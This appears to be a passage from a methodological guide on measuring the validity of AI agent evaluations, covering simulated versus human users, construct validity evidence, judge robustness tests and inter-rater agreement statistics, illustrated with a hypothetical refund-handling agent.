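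The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, recruiting about 40 for most groups. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. Each person attempted four of the tasks. The agent and the automatic check stayed the same, so differences in the results should come from the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the same design for its own comparison on τ-bench.

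With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average for these tasks was 50%, so the simulator looks fairly accurate overall. But on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. The average hides these errors because they partly cancel out. To measure them, Seshadri and colleagues used a version of expected calibration error:

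calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points.

Part of that error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. When an agent fails a task five times in a row, the cause is often bad luck as well as difficulty, so the agent would tend to do better on that task in new runs, even with the same simulator. A fresh set of simulated runs would have given a fairer comparison.

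The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator was less accurate for the Black speakers too, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers. A shop that tested only with simulated customers could miss the difference in success rates. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

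Simulated customers used polite words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked about twice as many questions. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, they blamed the person. These people were paid to act out someone else's problem, so some may have misread their instructions. But real customers also leave things out and misunderstand questions, and a support agent has to cope with that.

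The study covers one older agent, one language and one kind of work, so the refund shop can't use the study's figures to correct its score. But it can repeat the comparison on a small scale by running its suite with two or three simulators and asking some pilot customers to attempt the same tasks. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that graders can agree perfectly about conversations that misrepresent real users, so agreement between the shop's graders won't reveal the problem.

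The shop can also make its simulated customers less cooperative. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some groups. The pilot transcripts contain better examples to copy, such as the customer who answered a request for confirmation with "just sort it out". If every simulated customer replies "Yes, please refund $64 for the kettle", the suite can't test how the agent handles a vague answer.

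## Whether the score tracks the quality it names

Suppose the refund shop has repaired its tasks and checks, and its agent now scores 97% on what the shop calls policy compliance. The score could still partly reflect something else, such as politeness. If the LLM judge gives higher scores to polite agents, and every careful version the shop has tried was also polite, the score would look sensible until the shop tested a polite but careless agent. To find out what a score measures, a team has to compare it with other things it knows about its agents.

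### Validity as an argument from evidence

Psychologists faced this problem with qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly to check a test against. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking the predictions that follow from a theory of the quality. If the theory predicts that outgoing people have more friends, scores on a test of outgoingness should rise with the number of friends. Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to an interpretation and use of the scores rather than to the test. The refund shop's score might be good evidence about whether to let the agent pay small refunds but poor evidence about whether customers like the agent.

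The shop wants to read a higher score as meaning that the agent breaks the refund policy less often with real customers. Four kinds of evidence bear on that reading:

| Evidence | What to compute | What would count against the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (content validity) | The share of policy rules, and of common kinds of request, that the suite tests | No task tests one of the rules |
| Related measures (convergent validity) | Correlation with another measure of compliance, such as an audit by the finance team | Little or no correlation |
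| Unrelated measures (discriminant validity) | Correlation with qualities that shouldn't matter, such as politeness | A correlation as strong as the one with the audit |
| Outside results (predictive validity) | How often finance later reverses refunds from conversations that passed and from those that failed | Similar rates in both groups |

A metric can do well on three of these and fail the fourth. If few customers ask for refunds above $100, a suite with no such requests could still predict reversed refunds, but it would not test the approval rule.

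### Evidence in 445 published benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the quality it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions:

- 78.2% of the papers defined the quality, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
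- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to obtain.
- 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar quality.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.
- 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity.

The last figure is on the high side because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses tests that AI companies released without peer review.

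Convenient questions can leave gaps in coverage. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose easy numbers, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

The paper makes eight recommendations: define the quality, measure only that quality, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models that saw the questions in training, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim of validity. Measuring only the intended quality is difficult. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model can know the answer and still lose the point for a formatting error.

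Error analysis can show whether a score tracks the quality it names. If most of the refund agent's failed trials contain a real policy breach, that supports the metric. If most of them failed because a script couldn't read the agent's date format, the score partly measures formatting.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they want a clearer argument before anyone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

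### Comparing related and unrelated measures

Two measures of the same quality can agree because they share a method. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several qualities, each with several methods. Measures of the same quality should agree even when their methods differ, and should agree more closely than measures of different qualities do.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this design to 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and ran 53 models on them. For each pair of benchmarks, they computed Spearman's correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had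 trouble with answer formats, which left 48.

Capability benchmarks converged but did not discriminate. Rankings on two reasoning benchmarks agreed well, but rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well. Safety benchmarks often did not even converge, with correlations close to zero or negative among benchmarks for bias, among those for detecting unsafe content, and among those for refusing harmful requests. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly built, because a word like "bias" may cover several distinct qualities.

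They checked these results against the models' individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers in two ways, first using one ability per model for both benchmarks and then using a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks that shared a concept, compared with 0.032 for similar pairs of safety benchmarks.

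The largest improvement, 0.062, came from pairing tests of refusal with tests of over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The refund shop should look for the same pattern, because if a new version of its agent refuses more forbidden refunds but also more valid ones, it has become more cautious without getting better at applying the policy.

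Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared answer format each raised the correlation between two benchmarks, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Format had twice the effect (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a benchmark used an LLM judge, the effect of a shared judge format was 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared. If the refund shop uses one judge to score both compliance and politeness, a correlation between the two scores may come from the judge. The shop should compare the judge's compliance score with something that doesn't involve the judge, such as the finance team's audit.

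Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks had the wrong label. BBQ measures social bias with questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the text says only that they both go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. To see which label suited BBQ's accuracy score, the researchers computed:

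relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

The result was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so the score behaves more like a measure of reasoning. An over-refusal benchmark passed the same test, with values between −0.62 and −0.52 against three capability labels.

These comparisons have a common weakness, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Better models tend to do better at everything, so even two tests of quite different skills can rank models in the same order.

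### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

Latent factor models offer a way to look for distinct abilities beneath a general pattern of good and bad scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the method to 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The basic procedure has four steps:

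1. Put the scores in a table, *B*, with one row per test and one column per model.
2. Choose the number of hidden abilities, or factors. Kearns compared the patterns in the real scores with those in random tables of the same size, and kept five factors.
3. Fit the equation *B* = *LF* + *E*. Here *F* holds each model's level of each ability, *L* holds the *loadings*, which describe how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *E* holds the errors peculiar to each test, such as those from confusing wording.
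4. Read the loadings. Tests of the same ability should load heavily on the same factor, and tests of other abilities should not.

On the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. An earlier study had interpreted such a factor as general artificial ability. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected the models' size, since larger models tend to score higher on everything, and made two changes. The first was to let each ability depend on the number of parameters in the model, *n*:

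ability = *w* × log(*n*) + whatever size does not explain

The second change was to straighten the curve relating accuracy to ability. This curve tends to be S-shaped because a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions still gets a share *c* of them right, and no model can score above 1. Kearns replaced each score *b* with a rescaled version of log((*b* − *c*) / (1 − *b*)).

With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size. But the thesis also reports a model with the straightened scores and no information about size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Straightening the scores therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

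Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. The new model had a lower average error than a rival method that doesn't account for errors in individual tests (1.156 against 1.473), and it did better on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637).

The refund shop can't fit such a model to five versions of one agent, but it can still have the problem that worried Kearns. If each new version uses a larger language model, compliance, politeness and accuracy may all rise together, and a correlation between them won't show which one the metric measures.

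### Prediction as the hardest test

Tests can agree with one another because they share a flaw. A score's agreement with an outside result, such as a refund that finance has to reverse, is more convincing because that result doesn't depend on the team's tasks, criteria or judge.

Programming offers a good example, because a software project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). METR also mixed in human patches known to be good, to see how often maintainers reject acceptable work (LeadDev, *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*).

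After adjusting for that, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. Merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Some patches failed at their main purpose or broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written, and the tests didn't measure code quality.

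The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that automated tests can also make the opposite error. Tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. A SWE-bench score is reasonable evidence that an agent's code passes tests, but much weaker evidence that a maintainer would accept it.

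Merge decisions take expert time, so some researchers propose a cheaper form of prediction. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want leaderboards to favour agents whose rank carries over to unseen conditions. They work with agents for industrial maintenance and describe three tests of increasing difficulty:

- Rank the agents on some of the tasks and check the order on a random sample of the others.
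- Rank them on several kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check the order on a kind left out, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and check whether the order survives.

A correlation between two rankings describes a whole group of agents, so it can't by itself rank one agent above another. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest a score for each agent that starts from its average result and subtracts penalties if its rank shifts between conditions or its results vary widely between tasks. They have not yet set the size of the penalties or run the study. They say they would publish their position as refuted if criteria they fixed in advance are not met. One criterion is that old and new rankings correlate below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.

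Their main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, which compared rankings on public tasks with rankings on hidden ones. The correlation was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution track. The execution figure is imprecise because it covers so few teams, and its 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result suggests that rankings carried over fairly well, although average scores fell by 11.3 points.

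*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across eight agent benchmarks, its predictions of rankings held up better than its predictions of scores. This helps a shop choose between suppliers, but it helps less in deciding whether an agent has reached a 98% threshold, because the score itself must then carry over. In one maintenance benchmark that Patel and colleagues describe, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests had the vague wording that operators use.

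Even a ranking that passes all three of Patel and colleagues' tests might not predict results in a working factory. They acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override an agent.

The refund shop can get such data from its pilot, and it doesn't need many agents because every conversation is a separate observation. Suppose the metric passes 360 pilot conversations and fails 40. Over the next two months finance, without seeing the verdicts, reverses refunds from 3 of the 360 that passed (about 1%) and 14 of the 40 that failed (35%). The metric therefore predicts something the shop cares about. If both rates had been about 4%, the verdicts would have been useless for predicting reversals. But reversals cover only part of the policy, because finance will seldom notice when the agent refuses a valid refund.

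### Tests for a team with few agents

A small team learns very little from correlations between rankings. With four versions of an agent, two unrelated measures have a 1 in 24 chance of putting them in the same order. It is more useful to change something on purpose and see whether the score responds as it should.

The shop can start by scoring versions of the agent with known differences. If it deletes the 30-day rule from the agent's instructions, the score should fall, and most of the new failures should involve late refunds. If the score stays at 97%, perhaps no task depends on the rule, or the grader can't detect a breach. If the shop instead tells the agent to be curt and changes nothing else, the politeness score should fall while compliance stays about the same.

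Editing stored outputs gives the team even more control. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had a language model damage correct texts by known amounts and then checked whether automatic metrics gave the worse versions lower scores. For answers to questions, they defined six levels:

| Level | Change to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reword it and keep the meaning |
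| 1 | Simplify the wording or drop minor adjectives |
| 2 | Leave out a detail such as a name or date |
| 3 | Replace a detail with a plausible wrong one |
| 4 | Change the main subject or object |
| 5 | Give a fluent answer that is completely wrong |

To check this method against human judgement, they ranked metrics by how well each tracked the damage and again by how well each matched human ratings, then correlated the two rankings. On a set of questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian topics, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in several configurations. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for summaries, depending on the model and prompt that produced the damage, and from 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. So a metric that detects artificial damage may still match human ratings poorly, especially outside question answering. The study also covered metrics for short texts, not for the work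 of agents.

The refund shop could use the same idea to test the judge that decides whether the customer agreed to the refund before the agent paid it. Suppose it takes 50 transcripts that its finance and support staff agree are good, edits them in five ways and runs the judge on every version:

| Change to the 50 good transcripts | Should pass | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 49 |
| Reword the agent's messages and keep the meaning | 50 | 48 |
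| Double the length of the messages without adding substance | 50 | 49 |
| Remove the amount from the request for confirmation | 0 | 4 |
| Move the payment before the request for confirmation | 0 | 21 |
| Move the payment in the same way and add a warm apology | 0 | 34 |

Rewording and length make almost no difference, as the shop hoped. But the judge often misses a payment made too early, and it misses more of them when the agent apologises. The last two rows use the same transcripts, so the 13 extra passes must come from the apology or from the judge's inconsistency, which the shop can check by running the judge again. If the effect persists, the compliance score partly measures tone. Adding apologies only to good transcripts would probably not have revealed this, because the judge already passes nearly all of them.

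The table also shows how far the score would understate a real decline. Suppose a new version of the agent pays too early in 20 of 200 trials and does everything else correctly. Its score should be 90%, but the judge would pass about eight of those 20 trials, so the agent would score about 94%. The shop could fix this with a script that compares the times of the payment and the customer's agreement, and then run all six sets again.

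A person should check that each edit breaks the rule or leaves it intact, as intended. Eigler and colleagues also warn against using the same model to introduce the mistakes and judge them. The method covers only mistakes that someone thought to introduce, and real failures may be subtler than a payment moved to the wrong place.

Editing conversations would be more informative than correlating length with pass rates in unedited ones. Asking for confirmation takes an extra message, so longer conversations might deserve to pass more often.

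### Whether validity losses multiply

A score can lose validity at several stages. The tasks may not represent real requests, the simulated customers may not behave like real ones, and the grader may be wrong. Caban proposes that these losses multiply:

total validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × grading validity

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it remains. Caban calls the model a heuristic and a conceptual bound rather than a theorem.

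Multiplying the three numbers doesn't produce a percentage of anything in particular, because they aren't shares of the same thing. Caban defines the first as how closely the tasks match an ideal set, the second as how well simulated results agree with real ones, and the third as how consistently a grader agrees with an independent reference.

It also requires the losses to be independent. Suppose the three figures did describe shares of trials without a fault at each stage. If the faults were independent, 42% of trials would have none. With as much overlap as possible, 70% would have none, and with as little as possible, 25% would. So 0.42 is an upper limit only if something rules out overlapping faults. Caban adds that when models from one company write the tasks, play the customers and grade the results, shared biases can make each stage look better than it is.

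Multiplying the correlations between successive stages gives the exact correlation from the first stage to the last if the relationships are linear and each stage adds its own unrelated error. Nobody has shown that agent evaluations meet these conditions.

Caban could not calculate a total for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Most of them use a fixed grading rule, so there is no second grader to measure agreement with.

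Some of the other inputs are also questionable. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a task validity of 0.62 because a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. The same agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, so his method would give them 0.94.

The model is still a useful reminder that an accurate judge can't make up for unrealistic tasks. But the refund shop shouldn't report that its metric is 42% valid, or follow Caban's suggestion to redesign any evaluation that comes out at 0.30 or less. The shop can estimate the combined effect directly by running the suite on several versions of the agent, piloting each with real customers, and comparing the suite's scores with the breach rates finance finds.

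## Human judgements as the reference

When the refund shop tested its judge on edited conversations, it began with 50 transcripts that its finance and support staff agreed were good. Human verdicts like these, given on a sample of trials and used to check a team's other graders, are called *reference labels*. If the staff had missed a breach in one of the 50 and the judge had correctly failed that transcript, the shop would have counted the judge's verdict as an error.

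### Who labels and what they see

A labeller has to know enough to notice a breach. Any careful reader can tell whether a customer agreed to a $64 refund, but it may take someone from finance to see that a refund to a closed card will never arrive. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement among labellers, reports that labelling in fields such as law often requires experts. For general tasks such as judging sentiment, the combined labels of several non-experts can be highly reliable.

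James also warns that similar experts may agree because they share the same biases. Labellers from finance might all pass an unhelpful refusal that a support employee would question, so the shop should use people from both departments. It should also pay them by the hour, because a flat fee per transcript rewards rushing through the long ones. A tight deadline can lead labellers to take the same shortcuts, which may raise agreement without improving the labels.

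Each labeller should see the full transcript with its tool results, the final state of the database, and the policy that applied at the time. They should not see the judge's verdict, because some would adopt it and the judge would look more accurate than it is. The shop should also hide which version of the agent produced the transcript, in case a labeller hopes the new one will do well.

Labellers should work alone at first. If two people confer, their agreement no longer shows that the criterion is clear enough for each of them to apply. WebArena Verified, a corrected benchmark for agents that use websites, had a second person relabel every task without seeing the first person's labels, according to Caban. (The labels described faults in the tasks, not the agents' success.)

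### Which trials to label

Most of the shop's trials are good, so a random sample contains few failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a stream with 20 clear defects per 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, so missing one lowers a grader's estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. The usual remedy is *stratified sampling*, which divides the trials into groups and takes a fixed number from each.

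Suppose the shop has 1,000 trials and labels 50 from each of three groups:

| Group | Trials | Labelled | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders passed it every time | 800 | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Graders failed it every time | 100 | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| The judge changed its verdict between runs | 100 | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The labellers found failures in 61 of 150 transcripts (41%), which overstates the agent's failure rate because the shop deliberately chose suspicious trials. To estimate the true rate, the shop has to weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of all trials: 0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 13.6%.

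One more failure among the routine passes would raise this estimate by 1.6 points, compared with 0.2 points in either of the other groups. The shop should therefore label more routine passes if it mainly wants an accurate overall rate, but it needs more failures in the labelled sample if it wants to know how well the judge detects them. In both cases it should shuffle the transcripts, because a labeller who knows a transcript's group also knows the judge's verdict.

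The shop should set aside some of the labelled trials as a held-out set before anyone writes the judge's instructions. All trials of the same task should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the judge's instructions might include one cracked-kettle conversation as an example, and the shop would then test the judge on a nearly identical one.

### Settling disagreements

Labellers can settle a disagreement by discussing it, as the two in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) did after labelling separately. Discussion works well for catching oversights, because one labeller can point to a tool call that the other missed, but a senior manager can also overrule a junior employee who was right. A majority vote avoids this but doesn't take the labellers' reasons into account. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked each of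 their judges against the majority verdicts of five domain experts on 135 items.

The shop could combine these methods by letting labellers discuss each disputed trial and asking the policy's owner to decide any they can't resolve. It should keep the original verdicts, the reasons, the final verdict and a note of who decided. It has to calculate agreement from the original verdicts, because the final verdicts no longer show where the labellers disagreed.

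*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes labelling as a cycle. Experts label the same sample independently, study their disagreements, revise the criterion and then label fresh items. The items must be fresh because the experts have already discussed the answers to the old ones.

### Why raw agreement can mislead

Two labellers who pass every trial without reading it will agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

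kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the verdicts would match if each labeller kept their own pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals expected agreement, and negative when it is lower than that.

Here are two samples of 100 trials. The labellers agree on 84 trials in both:

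| | Mostly passes | Half passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail | 2 | 42 |
| Only the first labeller passes | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second labeller passes | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Expected agreement (kappa) | 82% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | **0.11** | **0.68** |

In the first sample, each labeller passes 90 trials. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. In the second, each passes 50, expected agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

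Kappa is low in the first sample because random verdicts with the same pass rates would match on 82 trials, and the labellers agreed on only two more. The low figure is a real warning that they rarely agreed on failures, although statisticians often call this result a paradox. At least one labeller marked 18 trials in the first sample as failures, but both did so for only two of them. In the second sample, they agreed on 42 of 58.

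Still, a low kappa doesn't prove that the labellers were careless, because the same two people could produce both columns. Suppose each gets about 9% of verdicts wrong, independently of the other and at the same rate on good and bad trials. The expected result is the second column if half the trials are good, and the first if 98.5% are. With 98.5% good, only one or two trials are really bad, so most of each labeller's ten fails are mistakes. The shop shouldn't use those fails as reference labels, but it should test the labellers on a sample with more bad trials before it replaces them.

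Kappa stops being useful in extreme cases. If one labeller passes everything and the other fails a few items, kappa is 0 however often they agree, as happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*. If both pass everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that stays high when one verdict dominates. It has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. For pass-or-fail labels, where *p* is the labellers' average pass rate:

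expected agreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

AC1's estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5. In the first sample it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. In the second sample it is 0.5, so AC1 is 0.68, the same as kappa.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) suggests that AC1 might always be appropriate. In the study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84% of the time on whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which looks far more reasonable given that nearly all the trials had randomised individuals.

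Another of their results, however, shows that relying on AC1 alone could hide a problem with the evaluators. When the same people classified each trial's design, agreement was 72%, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators chose the most common design so often partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise the others.

AC1 can also be high when the labellers haven't read the trials. Two labellers who each pass 90% of trials at random will agree about 82% of the time, which gives an AC1 of 0.78, only slightly below the 0.80 in the first sample. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 rests on a different model of chance, so replacing kappa with it changes the quantity being estimated.

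The refund shop uses its labels to find failures, so it shouldn't choose AC1 just because it gives a higher number. It should publish the four counts in the table and add kappa, AC1 or both.

### More labellers and other scales

Cohen's kappa fits only one arrangement, in which the same two people assign every trial to a category. James and Caban give similar advice for the others:

| Labels | Suitable statistic |
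|---|---|
| The same two people give every trial a pass or fail | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two people score every trial from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more people give each trial a pass or fail, with the same number of labels per trial | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some labels are missing, or several people use a 1-to-5 scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| People give scores on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation |

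Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, who can differ from one item to the next. It suits a shop where three of its eight supervisors label each transcript. It would be a poor choice for politeness scores from 1 to 5, because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as equal to one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

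alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The team chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha can be used with categories, ordered scales and numbers. It can also be used when labels are missing, such as when a supervisor is ill and labels only half the transcripts. With two labellers and no missing labels, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa. Alpha pools the labellers' pass rates while kappa keeps them separate, so the two are not equivalent, although James calls them that. In the first sample above, alpha is 0.12 and kappa is 0.11.

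An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between trials, rather than from differences between labellers or chance. Suppose one manager always scores politeness 10 points lower than another. A version that measures consistency ignores this gap, while one that measures absolute agreement counts it as disagreement. If the shop requires a minimum score of 80, it needs absolute agreement. Other versions measure the reliability of the average of several labellers' scores, which is steadier than one person's score. The shop shouldn't quote one of those if a single manager will do the scoring.

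### How much agreement is enough

The most familiar scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful. Caban objects that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has "no special authority in AI evaluation".

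Some papers also apply the scale to AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of video understanding, reports an AC1 of 0.879 and uses Landis and Koch to call its agreement "substantial to near-perfect". The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this use of the scale inappropriate because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. In the first sample above, the same labels would count as "slight" agreement by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

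Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, recommended at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban proposes 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. These thresholds depend on how the score will be used, but they are still conventions. They also mean little without a description of the sample, since the same two labellers could get 0.11 or 0.68 depending on which items they label.

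A sample of 100 may be too small for thresholds like Caban's. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.82 for the kappa of 0.68, which includes all three thresholds.

A better question for the shop is whether its labels are good enough for the decision it has to make. It wants to know whether its agent follows the policy in 98% of trials, but its labellers disagree about 16% of trials, so their labels can't settle that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a project in which six people kept revising their definitions until kappa reached 0.88, and only then tried an automated labeller. Even labels with a kappa of 1 can be wrong, because labellers can all make the same mistake.

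### What published evaluations report

Caban examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on evaluating agents and related topics, and reports that 26 (47%) gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic. His breakdown suggests a higher figure, because he counts another five papers separately that gave only raw agreement, which is not corrected for chance. Four others applied an agreement statistic to repeated runs of one model, which measures how consistent the model is but involves no second labeller.

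Caban used a purposive sample of prominent and relevant papers from nine categories, some of which he designed to illustrate failures, so 47% isn't an estimate for the whole field. The omission isn't always a fault. Five of the papers had no labelling study of their own, and some benchmarks, including τ-bench, grade with fixed code and so have no second grader to compare.

Caban coded all the papers himself. As a check, three language models from different companies each coded all 55 papers five times without seeing his answers. The four coders reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.549 on whether the paper had used it properly, and estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 61% to 84%. The count of 26 is therefore much better supported than Caban's broader finding that 80% of the papers fell short. No second person checked either figure, and 8 to 10% of the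 quotations the models offered as evidence did not appear in the papers.

### What a disagreement can mean

Two labellers may disagree because one missed something, because the criterion is vague, or because they hold different values. Their written reasons usually help to tell these apart. If a labeller readily changes a verdict when a colleague points to the relevant line, or reverses it on seeing the same transcript a month later, the disagreement was probably noise. Training, a clearer display or more labels per trial should reduce it. If the labellers interpret the wording of the criterion differently, the criterion is vague. If they agree about what happened and what the criterion means but not about whether the conduct was acceptable, their values differ.

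An agreement statistic can't show whether raters interpreted the question differently or interpreted it the same way and disagreed about the answer. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists evaluated language models' responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, which is worse agreement than random labels would give. He concludes that the quality they were rating needed a better definition. He may be right, but the psychiatrists could also have understood the question the same way and disagreed about what good care is.

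A single rater sometimes finds more than one verdict reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy* and attributes it to missing context or an incomplete definition of the quality being rated. Most labelling forms hide it by making people choose one answer.

Suppose ten labellers decide whether "just sort it out" counts as agreeing to a refund, and six choose pass. Those six may be certain that it does and the other four certain that it doesn't, or all ten may think either verdict is defensible, and the completed forms would look the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people answer, nobody can recover the underlying opinions from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to answer when both verdicts seem defensible.

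How labellers handle doubtful trials affects the choice of an LLM judge. If the judge always fails these trials and the labellers usually pass them, the two will appear to disagree even when they consider the same verdicts reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested two ways of choosing judges, using 11 rating tasks and nine language models. Compared with judges chosen using *response sets*, in which a labeller marks every defensible answer, judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels were up to 31% worse at filtering out bad outputs or estimating how common they were.

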